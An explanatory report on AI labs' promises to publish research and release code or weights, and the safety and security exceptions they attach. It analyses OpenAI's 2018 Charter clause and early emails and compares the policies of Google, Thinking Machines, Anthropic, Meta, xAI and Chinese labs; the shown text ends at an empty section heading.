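# AI labs' commitments to publish research and share code, and their exceptions for safety

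## What AI labs publish and why they promised to

AI labs are the companies and research institutes that develop artificial-intelligence systems. Several leading labs have publicly promised to publish their research or share their code, and most made an exception for cases where release could cause harm. The best-known promise is in the Charter, a statement of principles that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, issued in April 2018. Researchers in machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data, were making their papers freely available years before OpenAI existed. OpenAI's founders adopted the practice in 2015 and added their own argument for it, based on concerns about power and safety.

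### What a lab can share

A modern AI model is a large set of numbers, called weights, that a training program adjusts as it processes text, images or other data. Anyone with the finished weights can run and alter the model. Weights are one of several things a lab could release, each useful to outsiders in a different way.

| What the lab shares | What an outsider gets |
|---|---|
| Research paper | An account of a method or finding, often reviewed by other scientists |
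| Training code | The programs that produced the model, for anyone with the data and computers to run them |
| Training data | The material the model learned from |
| Weights | The model itself, to run, study and change without asking the lab |
| Technical report | The lab's own unreviewed description of a model, as detailed as the lab chooses |
| System card | The lab's safety tests of a model and the risks it knows about |
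| Paid access | Use of the model over the internet, on the lab's terms |

Firms often publish a technical paper with a new model, and more recently a "model card" with some information about the data, but *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) says these are typically not enough to replicate the model.

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. It published a system card for the model and sells access to it, but kept the weights, training code and data private. Customers can also adjust the model to their own needs through the paid service, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by an international group of experts. So "we publish" is true of GPT-5 only if it refers to the system card. Meta lets people download the weights of its Llama models, under a restrictive licence, along with the code needed to run them, but does not release the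 training code or datasets.

Some developers release everything. The Swiss team behind *Apertus 1.5* (2026) released weights, training code and evaluation code under a permissive licence, and identified every dataset it used, all of them public. People call both Llama and Apertus "open", which causes a good deal of confusion. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains definitions of open-source software, asks for weights, code to run the model and "sufficiently detailed" information about the data, though not the data itself. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) describes that compromise as contested, and classifies OpenAI's gpt-oss, some of whose weights anyone may download, as "partially open". OpenAI withholds GPT-5's weights, so a general statement about the company's openness will be wrong about one model or the other.

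Withholding research is also different from delaying a product. A lab that spends three extra months testing a model before selling it may have published the method long before. Conversely, Apple offered its voice assistant Siri for years while it banned its researchers from publishing, as Reisinger (2016) reported in Fortune in *Apple Has Finally Published Its First AI Research Paper*. Other scientists had no account of the work behind the product. A product's launch date is therefore poor evidence of whether a lab has kept a promise to publish its research.

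### How publishing became the custom

In October 2001 forty members of the editorial board of the *Machine Learning Journal* resigned together. In their letter, which the Berkeley researcher Michael Jordan (2001) circulated as *Leading ML researchers issue statement of support for JMLR*, they objected that unrestricted access to the journal cost a university $1,050 a year and an individual $120, even though articles could be distributed online for almost nothing. None of that money went to authors, and the letter argued that authors could expect the widest possible readership in return for their work. The editors supported the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, founded the year before, which made every article free and left the copyright with its author. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell were among those who signed.

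The editors asked for free papers but did not mention code or data, which researchers came to share less consistently. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom described the practice of the mid-2010s in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). Researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it on preprint servers, where scientists put papers before review. They sometimes released the source code as well. All four companies had also given away software platforms that anyone could use to build machine-learning systems.

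Companies seem to publish research mostly to hire people. Sam Work (2016) interviewed twelve machine-learning researchers in universities and industry in the summer of 2016 for *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning*, a master's dissertation at University College London. The interviewees in industry all still cared about publishing, and understood that their employers allowed it to attract other researchers and appear to be at the cutting edge. One company paid its staff a bonus for papers. A few interviewees said that corporate life could slow publication without preventing it. The big conferences had become places to recruit, and attendance at the largest, Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS), had tripled in five years to 3,800. Work acknowledged that the sample was small and that the interviewees had mostly recommended one another.

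Apple's secrecy also led some to doubt that it was at the forefront of AI, and Reisinger reported that its ban on publishing had hurt its ability to attract top talent. Business Insider's *Apple is finally going to start publishing its AI research* recalled an interview in which Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook and used the freedom to publish as a selling point, made the same criticism. High pay does not seem to have solved Apple's recruiting problem. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, wrote to a colleague in February 2016 that Apple was "a bit desperate", was offering people $550,000 in cash, and was getting nobody good. His message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, but he was a rival recruiter and did not mention secrecy as the reason. In December 2016 Apple relented and published its first AI paper, on teaching computers to recognise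 images using simulated pictures.

Bostrom explained that researchers want to publish because a paper shows other employers what they can do. The most talented young people gain the most from this, so a company that wants to attract them has a reason to be open besides altruism. He listed other benefits for companies. A firm that does original research keeps the skill to absorb other people's discoveries. Copying takes time, so the originator of an idea has a head start even after publishing it. A company can also give software away and sell the support. Releasing source code with a paper makes it easier for outsiders to repeat the work and build on it, which can bring improvements back to the company.

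Reputation still matters a good deal. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) lists fundraising among the benefits of a technical reputation. In *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), which draws on interviews with people from 14 open language-model projects, an interviewee at the Thai firm SCB 10X said that if a company has only a private model, "no one will know how good your model is."

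None of this obliges a company to publish everything, or to keep publishing once a secret is worth more to it than the recruits it would attract by publishing. Nor does it oblige a company to let others use what it publishes, since it could describe an invention in full at a conference and still hold the patent on it. Bostrom pointed out that the hiring motive is a reason to avoid trade secrets but "not necessarily" a reason to avoid patents.

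### OpenAI's announcement of December 2015

OpenAI's founders announced it on December 11, 2015, during the NIPS conference in Montreal, as a non-profit research company with $1 billion in pledges. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, were co-chairs. Ilya Sutskever from Google directed the research, and Bengio, who had signed the 2001 letter, was an adviser. OpenAI (2015) wrote that researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work" as papers, blog posts or code, and that it would also share any patents it held with everyone.

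That sentence makes a firmer commitment on patents than on publication. OpenAI said it would encourage researchers to publish, which left the choice to them and did not commit the organisation to publishing anything in particular. The sentence mentions papers, blog posts and code, but not weights or training data. It does commit OpenAI to sharing its patents, though OpenAI could also meet that commitment by never filing any. Altman went much further when the journalist Steven Levy interviewed him and Musk about the launch, saying, "Anything the group develops will be available to everyone." People who later accused OpenAI of breaking its word could have meant either statement, though Altman's is far easier to break.

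The founders' first public statement included a safety proviso that is missing from the text on OpenAI's website today. The website has the founders hoping for AI "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". The press release that Ariel Conn (2015) posted as *OpenAI Announced* on the Future of Life Institute's site on the day of the announcement has "as is possible safely", and so does the passage that MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* quoted a day later. Someone probably removed "safely" early, since a blogger quoted the shorter form within the week, although the blogger may have misquoted the text. The word qualified the spread of AI in general and did not apply to the sentence about publishing.

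### The case for openness and the first objections

The founders wanted to spread AI widely because they feared it would end up in few hands. Musk told Levy that having many AIs was probably better than having a small number. Altman wanted individuals to be able to use AI, instead of there being "a single entity that is a million times more powerful than any human". When Levy asked whether a Dr. Evil would use it too, Musk said they had debated that quite a bit. Altman argued that most humans are good and together restrain the bad ones, and that many AIs would probably stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He said nothing could stop a single dominant AI that went wrong or fell into the wrong hands.

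Six days after OpenAI's launch, the widely read blog Slate Star Codex criticized this argument in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). The post treated Dr. Evil as a smaller danger than Dr. Amoral, who means no harm but wants to finish first. A careful team might discover the principles of advanced AI and hold off building it until the tests were done. If that team had published everything, Dr. Amoral could use its plans to build the AI immediately, so openness would let the least careful developer set the pace. The post conceded that Altman's reasoning works if AI improves slowly and is easy to control, because there would then be many roughly equal systems and it would matter who owned them. But it called both conditions doubtful and argued that the founders had not shown that monopoly was bad enough to justify the risk.

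This seems to be the central problem, and Bostrom's paper worked it out in more detail. Suppose that making an AI safe takes six months of extra work after it is otherwise finished. A developer with a long lead has time for that work, but one whose rivals all have the same algorithms does not, and the more rivals there are, the more likely it is that at least one will skip it. Bostrom also questioned whether many AIs would keep each other in check, since AIs built from the same published code may all have the same flaw. He agreed with the founders that openness would make it less likely that one developer could monopolise the benefits, and he expected a lab that chose to be somewhat more open about its basic research to do net good in the short and medium term. He thought openness about safety techniques looked good on any time scale.

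Others thought OpenAI's plan was not open enough. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning who had chaired NIPS that year, argued in *OpenAI won't benefit humanity without data-sharing* (2015) that most companies make money by feeding vast amounts of data to fairly simple algorithms, so free algorithms would do little for people without data. Bill Hibbard replied to the Slate Star Codex post in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He wanted the public to overwhelmingly oppose secret, large-scale AI projects, and counted open source as part of that. In August 2016, Viktoriya Krakovna's *Clopen AI* reported disagreement about openness both inside and outside the AI safety community.

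In private, the founders were closer to their critics than Altman's interview suggests. The email archives show that Altman wrote to Musk in June 2015, six months before the launch, about an "ongoing conversation" over what to open-source. In November he proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. Musk objected to other parts of that plan but not to this one. Three days before the announcement, Musk told Altman that its whole point was "to attract top talent".

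On January 2, 2016, someone whose name is redacted sent Musk the Slate Star Codex post and asked for his counter-arguments. Sutskever replied for the group but did not really offer any. He wrote that as AI came closer, it would make sense "to start being less open". He said the "Open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", even though sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup". After Musk sued, OpenAI (2024) quoted this exchange to show that he had never understood the mission as a promise to give away the most advanced systems. In the text of OpenAI's post, the quotation stops at "science", just before the remark about recruitment.

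The email is good evidence of what the leaders intended, but recruits and the public could not read it, so it is poor evidence of what they had reason to expect. Some of the reservation reached outsiders fairly soon. In March 2016 a fact-checker for Wired asked whether OpenAI was giving away all of its research. Brockman drafted a reply, which Musk approved, saying that giving it away was best for now but that later it might be better "not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". That June, in *OpenAI technical goals*, OpenAI (2016) still said it wanted to "share our plans and capabilities along the way".

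Before it published its Charter, OpenAI said on its mission page that it would "not keep information private for private benefit", but that in the long term it expected to create "formal processes for keeping technologies private when there are safety concerns". Its 2015 announcement had neither ruled out secrecy for profit nor allowed it for safety.

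## What OpenAI's 2018 charter says about publishing

The Charter OpenAI issued in April 2018 addresses publishing only in its final paragraph, the two-sentence publication clause. The Charter omits both of the statements about secrecy on OpenAI's mission page.

OpenAI said the Charter described a strategy it had refined over two years, with feedback from people inside and outside the organisation. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI committed to principles under four headings: broadly distributed benefits, long-term safety, technical leadership and cooperative orientation. The publication clause is at the end of the section on cooperative orientation.

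In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it was "committed to providing public goods that help society navigate the path to AGI". At the time, this included "publishing most of our AI research". OpenAI expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce its "traditional publishing" in the future, and to make it more important to share research on safety, policy and standards.

A week before the charter's release, Altman emailed a draft to Musk, who had left the board that February. Musk replied, "Sounds fine". OpenAI changed a few words after that draft ("assiduously" became "diligently") but left the publication clause the same.

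### The wording, phrase by phrase

Economists call something a public good if nobody can be shut out of it and one person's use leaves no less for others. A published paper fits that definition, but a free chatbot does not quite, because the company can close anyone's account. Many people would still call the chatbot a public good. OpenAI did not define the term, but Brockman had used a similar phrase in a January 2018 email to Musk. His list of what OpenAI must do to keep "the moral high ground" included being perceived as "a place that provides public good to the research community", so he, at least, probably had research in mind.

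The phrase "most of our AI research" describes what OpenAI was publishing in April 2018. It is hard to check, because only OpenAI knew what it had held back. "Most" is also ambiguous, since a lab could publish ninety minor findings and keep back ten important ones, and so publish most of its papers but not most of what mattered. In the same January email, Brockman wrote "We don't encourage paper writing" to explain why OpenAI did not judge itself by how many papers conferences accepted. In 2015, OpenAI had announced that it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish. These are different policies, though a lab could publish "most" of its research under either one if it wrote up nearly all its work.

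The clause covers research and does not mention code, weights or training data. It therefore does not directly apply to OpenAI's decision to keep GPT-5's weights private, but it would directly apply to a decision not to explain how the company trained the model.

The rest of the clause is a forecast. "Security" could refer to hackers, thieves or national security, and OpenAI did not say which. "Traditional publishing" presumably means papers, which leaves room for sharing results in other ways. OpenAI also expected sharing safety, policy and standards research to become more important, but did not promise to share more of it.

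The clause does not specify who decides what is too dangerous to publish, how to judge the danger, or how long OpenAI may withhold a finding. The Charter is more exact about competition. OpenAI promised to stop competing with any careful, well-intentioned project that came close to AGI first, and gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

In November 2015 Altman proposed a bylaw requiring the board's consent before the release of dangerous technology, but the bylaws that OpenAI adopted in January 2016 have no such rule. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with California's attorney general, includes these bylaws. They put all of the corporation's activities under the board's direction, so the board could have decided what to publish, but they did not require anyone to get its consent first.

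The Charter lists only safety and security as reasons to withhold research. It omits competition, which OpenAI's leaders had discussed about ten weeks before issuing it. On January 31, 2018, Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher who had moved to Tesla, wrote to Musk that other companies could copy a published advance almost immediately. He warned that if OpenAI could not seriously compete with Google but kept doing research in the open, it might be helping Google "for free". Musk forwarded the message to Sutskever and Brockman and called it exactly right. OpenAI's leaders may have rejected Karpathy's argument, or they may have preferred not to put it in a statement of principles.

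### Three readings

The clause could require OpenAI to publish its research unless safety or security requires otherwise. It could require OpenAI only to provide some public good, with publishing as the 2018 example. Or it could be a forecast that creates no obligation.

Suppose OpenAI's researchers find a way to train the same model with a third less computing power. The method has no apparent harmful use, but the company keeps it secret so that a rival's costs stay high. If OpenAI has a duty to publish, it has violated that duty, because it has no safety reason for the secrecy. It might reply that it only has to publish "most" of its research, and that one secret among a hundred papers meets that standard. That defence weakens as the secrets add up, or if the one secret is worth more than the hundred papers. If OpenAI only has to provide some public good, it has done nothing wrong as long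 as the public gets something else useful. If the clause is a forecast, OpenAI has broken no commitment, although it would have been wrong about why its publishing would decline.

Other invented cases separate the two kinds of duty further.

| What OpenAI does | Under a duty to publish unless safety or security requires otherwise | Under a duty to provide some public good |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps a harmless efficiency method secret to stay ahead of a rival | Breach, unless most research still comes out | No breach, if it provides something else |
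| Withholds a method that would help someone design a pathogen | No breach | No breach, if it provides something else |
| Publishes its safety research, but keeps all work on making models more capable secret for profit | Breach, if that work is most of its research | No breach |
| Publishes the efficiency method three years late, after rivals have found it | Unclear, since the clause has no time limit | No breach, if it provides something else |
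| Publishes nothing and gives no reason | Breach | Breach, unless a free chatbot counts |

Many readers will take the clause as a duty to publish, because OpenAI named only one kind of reason for not publishing and readers will expect it to publish when that reason doesn't apply. AGORA, an online collection of AI governance documents, summarises OpenAI's Charter as a commitment to "publish its research while acknowledging potential safety and security constraints". However, the summary was still awaiting a second editor's review, and AGORA's separate note on the clause mentions only public goods. Karpathy, then at OpenAI, expressed a similar view in an interview soon after the 2015 launch, saying that the company was "not obligated to share everything" but that "the spirit of the company is that we do by default".

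The charter's grammar favours the looser duty. OpenAI committed itself to providing public goods, and "Today this includes" makes publishing one item on a list that could change. OpenAI had earlier said it would not keep information private for private benefit. That statement would have settled the efficiency case against OpenAI, but the charter does not repeat it. The looser duty is probably the most accurate reading of the two sentences, though it requires so little that a few useful safety papers a year might satisfy it.

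The word "committed" counts against the view that the clause binds nobody, though "we expect" fits that view. The expectation also concerns OpenAI's own conduct, which OpenAI controls. OpenAI has also written the Charter into contracts. When it set up a for-profit arm in 2019, it announced that all investors and employees signed agreements putting the obligation to the Charter first. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), for a company in the same group, includes a notice that the mission and the Charter's principles "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". If publishing is one of those principles, the notice defeats the efficiency case, because profit ranks below publishing. If the principle is only to provide public goods, the notice adds no commitment to publish papers. Whether a court would enforce any of this is a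 separate question.

OpenAI could weaken its duty to publish by describing almost any commercial secret as a safety measure. In the Charter, it worried about AGI development becoming "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", and it said it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have any influence. Bostrom had already linked safety to being ahead, arguing that a developer with a long lead has time to make its system safe. On that view, keeping a rival behind is a precaution, and publishing the efficiency method would be harmful because it would speed up everyone. This view might be correct, but a safety exception that covers everything useful to a competitor leaves hardly any duty to publish. For the duty to have content, OpenAI would need to identify a danger specific to each paper it withholds, which the Charter doesn't require.

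### What OpenAI had told the authorities

OpenAI's earlier texts vary a good deal in how firmly they commit it to sharing its work. It filed its certificate of incorporation, the non-profit's founding document, in Delaware on December 8, 2015, three days before the public announcement. According to the certificate, the corporation "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". To open-source something is to release it under a licence that lets anyone use and change it.

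Two phrases weaken the certificate's commitment to open-source technology. "Seek to" promises only an effort, and "when applicable" leaves open what would make open-sourcing applicable and who would judge. Unlike the publication clause, the commitment has no explicit exception for safety, though "for the public benefit" could serve as one, since a release that endangered people would hardly benefit them. "Technology" certainly includes code and arguably includes weights, neither of which the publication clause mentions, but the certificate does not mention papers. If OpenAI published every paper it wrote but released no software, only the certificate would give anyone grounds to complain.

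OpenAI made a much firmer statement when it applied for tax exemption in September 2016. ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*, an Associated Press report, quoted the application. OpenAI told the tax authority that sharing research with the public was "central to the mission", that it "will regularly release its research results on its website", and that it would share its software under open-source licences. It also said it had no plan "to play any role in developing commercial products or equipment". The quoted passages don't include the words "seek to" or an exception for safety. OpenAI received the exemption that November.

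OpenAI later removed some of this language. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, compared the mission descriptions in the non-profit's annual tax returns. The 2016 description ended with a wish to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". OpenAI dropped those words from the return for 2018, the year of the Charter. In 2020 it also rewrote the certificate, changing "open source" to "distribute" in the corporation's aim for its technology, but keeping the requirement that this be for the public benefit and "when applicable".

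In its *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) to California's attorney general, a coalition of non-profits, foundations and labour leaders objected to the new wording. The petitioners conceded that there was "reason for concern about open source AI" but argued that OpenAI had made the change to maximise profits. The timing is consistent with that argument, since OpenAI had taken in its first profit-seeking investors the year before, in 2019. It is equally consistent with a growing worry about misuse, because OpenAI also hesitated to release its language model GPT-2 in 2019.

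### Whether OpenAI changed its mind

In 2023, Altman and Sutskever both described OpenAI as having once believed in complete openness and later changed its mind. In a footnote added that February to OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman wrote that the company had been "wrong in our original thinking about openness" and had moved away from "thinking we should release everything". *OpenAI is getting trolled for its name after refusing to be open* (Mollman, 2023), an article in Fortune, quotes Sutskever as saying in an interview the next month, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." If AGI was going to be unbelievably potent, he said, "it just does not make sense to open-source".

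In an email of January 2, 2016, Sutskever already expected OpenAI to become less open and saw nothing wrong with not sharing the science. His 2023 argument, that very powerful AI is too dangerous to hand out, is more or less the one he had accepted in 2016. OpenAI's leaders expected from the start to become less open, so "release everything" describes, at most, their policy for the early years.

OpenAI published the email in March 2024 in a post that listed Sutskever as an author, so he had put his name to both accounts within a year. Both can be true if the mission is separate from the method. Someone could believe, as OpenAI claims in the post, that the mission never implied open-sourcing AGI, and also think that OpenAI had given away too much. Brockman had drawn this distinction in January 2016, when he said that only the mission was immutable and that "everything else is a tactic". He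 also foresaw keeping some code proprietary for an important collaboration, though only as a very rare exception.

OpenAI left Sutskever's remark about recruitment out of the post's main text but included it in the attached emails, which sdan (2024), a user of the code-sharing site GitHub, copied out. In the Charter, OpenAI called publishing a public good, but recruitment was the only reason Sutskever gave for sharing. By his reasoning, OpenAI would have no further reason to publish once it could attract researchers without doing so.

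OpenAI's reason for withholding research changed. It was danger in the 2016 email, and safety and security in the Charter. In the 2023 interview, according to Mollman, Sutskever said that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". The email is good evidence that the founders did not believe in permanent openness, but it is not evidence against the complaint that OpenAI began to withhold research for a reason it had never announced.

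There was at least one real change of mind later. On January 31, 2025, a Reddit user asked Altman whether OpenAI would consider publishing its research. Fortune (2025) reported that he was in favour, that the company was discussing it, and that he wrote, "I personally think we have been on the wrong side of history here". He would have had little reason to say so if OpenAI had just been following a sound plan from 2016.

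### The principles of April 2026

In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) set out five principles for OpenAI's work: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. None of them mentions publishing research. The closest is resilience, under which OpenAI will work with other companies and governments on new risks and use its models to help secure open-source software. Under democratization, Altman wrote that AI labs should not make the key decisions about AI alone. He did not add that outsiders would need to know what the labs have found to share in those decisions. His one example of withholding a model's weights was GPT-2, and he called the worry about releasing them "misplaced".

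Under adaptability, Altman makes a new promise: "we will be transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change". Brockman had said almost the same thing in January 2016, but he made an exception, which Altman does not, for cases where the explanation would itself be unsafe.

Altman did not mention the Charter or say whether the new principles replace it. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), a report by the German technology site heise, treated them as a rewriting of the company's principles. It contrasted the Charter's focus on safety and long-term risk with the new emphasis on economic benefits and political power, and did not discuss publishing. But the Charter was still on OpenAI's website two months later, in June 2026.

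If the Charter is still in force, so is its publication clause, though the word "today" in that clause was written eight years ago. If the new principles replaced the Charter, OpenAI dropped its commitment to public goods without explaining when, how or why, in the same document in which it promised to explain such changes. The new list also omits the operating principle that publishing was an example of, so it would not help OpenAI much to reply that publishing was never a principle itself.

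## How other labs' commitments differ

OpenAI's Charter leaves unclear whether the company should publish a finding that nobody has a reason to withhold. Other labs have been clearer, but their approaches differ considerably. Some publish unless someone objects, some keep everything internal unless someone makes a case for release, and others publish safety research but not capabilities research. Some release model weights without necessarily explaining how they trained the model.

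| Lab | What happens if nobody objects | Exception | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Publishes research (2018 principles) | Sharing must be "responsible" | Dropped in 2025; a narrower clause on safety remains |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Publishes posts, papers and code | None stated for research | Renewed in July 2026 |
| Anthropic | Publishes safety research, keeps capabilities research | The rule holds "generally" | Still on its website |
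| Meta | Releases weights (2024 letter) | Models too risky to open | Now releases some models and not others |
| xAI | Releases a model's weights once its successor is out | None stated | Two models released by August 2025, one of them late; Grok 3 due around February 2026 |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot | Release weights | None stated | Both had leading open-weight models in August 2026 |
| Alibaba | Releases many models' weights | Keeps some of its best models | Kept Qwen4-Max closed in November 2026 |
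| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Keeps results internal | A specific benefit to safety from release | Matters little since a change of strategy in 2024 |
| Safe Superintelligence | Has promised nothing | Not applicable | Nothing to keep or break |

Labs differ on whether they would publish a method that trains the same model with a third less computing power. Thinking Machines, a start-up led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, plans to publish such methods. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, would normally keep the method secret, even if it were harmless in itself. Meta could use it to train a model, then give the model away without describing the method. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit in Berkeley that studies how to make advanced AI safe, would keep it secret unless someone could explain how releasing it would help.

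### Google and Thinking Machines

Google issued its AI principles in June 2018, two months after OpenAI's Charter. In the copy kept by Design Principles FTW (2024), Google promised to "responsibly share AI knowledge by publishing educational materials, best practices, and research" so that more people could develop useful applications. The nearest thing to a safety exception in that sentence is the word "responsibly", which could cover almost anything. The aim also limits the promise, since a paper on the faults of Google's own products might not help people develop useful applications.

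In an early progress update, Google reported that its researchers had published more than 200 papers and articles in a year on putting the principles into practice, covering subjects such as fairness, safety and privacy. The figure includes only work of this kind, so outsiders can't use it to work out how much of its other research Google kept back.

Google rewrote the principles in February 2025. Most of the attention went to the dropped pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance, but Google also removed the sentence about publishing research. It now says it will share what it learns about safety, a clause still listed on November 18, 2026 by ConductAtlas, a site that records changes in companies' policies. This commitment is much smaller, because Google could meet it with a blog post or a talk and no longer has to publish anything about making models more capable. Google DeepMind,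 the company's main AI lab, has delayed some papers for competitive reasons.

By contrast, when Thinking Machines launched in February 2025, it wrote, "We plan to frequently publish technical blog posts, papers, and code." This is a plan, which is weaker than a promise, but it has no stated exception for safety or competition. The company said that knowledge of how the most advanced systems are trained had become concentrated in the top labs, and that this limited public debate and people's ability to use AI well. It also expected sharing to improve its own research culture.

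Thinking Machines' early record fits its plan. In July 2025 Murati wrote that the company would soon share "our best science", VentureBeat reported, and between September 10 and October 27 it posted four pieces of research on its blog, *Connectionism*. John Schulman and colleagues wrote about an efficient way of adapting large models, and Kevin Lu and colleagues about training a model with guidance from a stronger one. Both subjects are commercially valuable, and the company sells a service for adapting models, so a more secretive lab would probably have kept these findings private.

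Thinking Machines' record on models is more mixed. In July 2026 it released the weights of Inkling, its first model, under a licence that lets anyone use and change it. It held back a smaller version until it had finished testing, and Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* later confirmed the release of both. But Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found the model card much shorter than he had come to expect from American labs, and wrote that the document on training data had "almost nothing of interest in it".

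The same month, in *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, the company renewed its promise to publish research "because the power to shape AI requires deep understanding of how it's made". Inkling falls short of that standard because outsiders learn little about what went into it, though they can alter it freely. The company has not promised to open later models. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) suggested that Murati might decide case by case, according to the risk.

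### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides the company's research into three kinds. Capabilities research makes AI better at tasks in general. "Alignment capabilities" research develops ways of training AI to be helpful, honest and harmless, and "alignment science" checks whether those methods work. Anthropic generally does not publish its capabilities research because, it wrote, "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress".

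That reason covers far more research than OpenAI's "safety and security concerns" appear to. Anthropic's definition of capabilities research includes anything that makes language models more efficient, so Anthropic does not need to show that a particular paper would help someone build a weapon. It feared that rapid progress itself would set off races in which companies or countries deploy systems that nobody can trust. It also believed that it had to build the most advanced models to do serious safety research. Not publishing was a way to do that while helping others build such models as little as possible.

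Anthropic is at least candid about this policy, since it never promised to publish capabilities research. But the policy is also very convenient for a company that sells access to its models. A lab that cared only about profit would keep the same findings secret, so readers cannot infer Anthropic's motive from its secrecy.

Anthropic's handling of the first Claude is better evidence of its motives. It trained the model in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it, then began to deploy it once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. Anthropic presumably lost customers by waiting. But this is its own account, and the company had much less business to lose at the time.

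The statement was still on Anthropic's website in the second half of 2026. It contains no matching promise to publish all safety research, though Anthropic described a practice of releasing "a steady stream" of it. The line between safety and capabilities research is also hard to draw.

### Labs that release weights

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the best-known case for giving models away in a July 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He argued that open models would stop power from concentrating in a few companies, and said Meta could release its Llama models without undercutting its revenue because its business did not depend on selling access to them. But in April 2024 he had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had not committed to releasing everything, and that Meta would hold a model back if a change in its abilities made release irresponsible.

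A year later, Meta gave the exception more emphasis. In *Personal Superintelligence*, dated July 30, 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that AI far beyond human ability would raise new safety concerns, and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*, took this as a sign that Meta might be preparing to retreat from open source. In April 2026, Meta launched its new flagship, Muse Spark, as a closed model. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called this a pivot from Meta's earlier strategy. Quartz (2026) reported that Meta hoped to open later versions.

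The closure lasted about four months. On August 10 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a small model that runs on a personal computer, and promised to open a version of Muse Spark within weeks. ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) described Muse Glimmer's licence as "permissive". Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that Meta was resuming open releases now that its new AI division was operating. That suggests the pause was at least partly due to the company's reorganisation, and not only to the risks Zuckerberg had written about.

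Meta kept the August promise nine weeks later. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced the weights of a model with 816 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). The model can run at home on two powerful Apple desktop computers. Its licence has "limited commercial terms", so it comes with more restrictions than the small model.

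Meta's safety exception now includes a procedure, which OpenAI's Charter never had. Zuckerberg said that Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release met them. In October, Meta reported that Muse Spark Open had received extra safety training and met the thresholds in its safety framework, but did not mention the directors. It put detailed results in the model card and promised a full evaluation report "soon". Thousands of people might have the weights by the time that report appeared, and a bad result would come too late to change the decision to release them.

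Elon Musk's company xAI has a simpler rule. Musk said in February 2025 that it would generally open each version of its Grok model once the next one was fully out. xAI had released the first Grok in March 2024, within a week of promising to. Grok 2 was due once Grok 3 was stable, which Musk expected within a few months, but xAI released the weights of Grok 2.5 only in August 2025, after launching Grok 4. The licence forbade using the model to train other models. Musk said Grok 3 would follow in about six months.

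Releasing last year's model protects sales of this year's and probably adds little to what a criminal can already download. It doesn't help outsiders scrutinize the system much, because they can examine it only after most people have stopped using it.

Chinese labs have made fewer formal promises and have mostly shown their intentions by releasing models. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that secrecy gives only a temporary lead and that the company would not turn to closed models. He also said researchers take satisfaction in seeing others follow their work. American companies had kept publishing for a similar reason, because it helped them recruit researchers. In January 2025 DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, along with a paper on its training.

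By August 2026, the leading open-weight models included DeepSeek's V4-Flash, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max (Scott, *Foreign Policy Journal*, 2026). Kimi K3 came close to the best American systems, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), so Moonshot was giving away a model it could plausibly have sold.

Alibaba has been less consistent. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that he wanted its Qwen models to become the Android of the AI era. In November 2026 Bloomberg reported that the company had launched its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, without releasing the weights. It had also withheld the weights of Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max in 2025, so this looks like a return to its earlier practice. This may still fit the Android comparison, since Google gives away the core of that system but keeps many of its own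 apps closed.

### Labs that keep results to themselves

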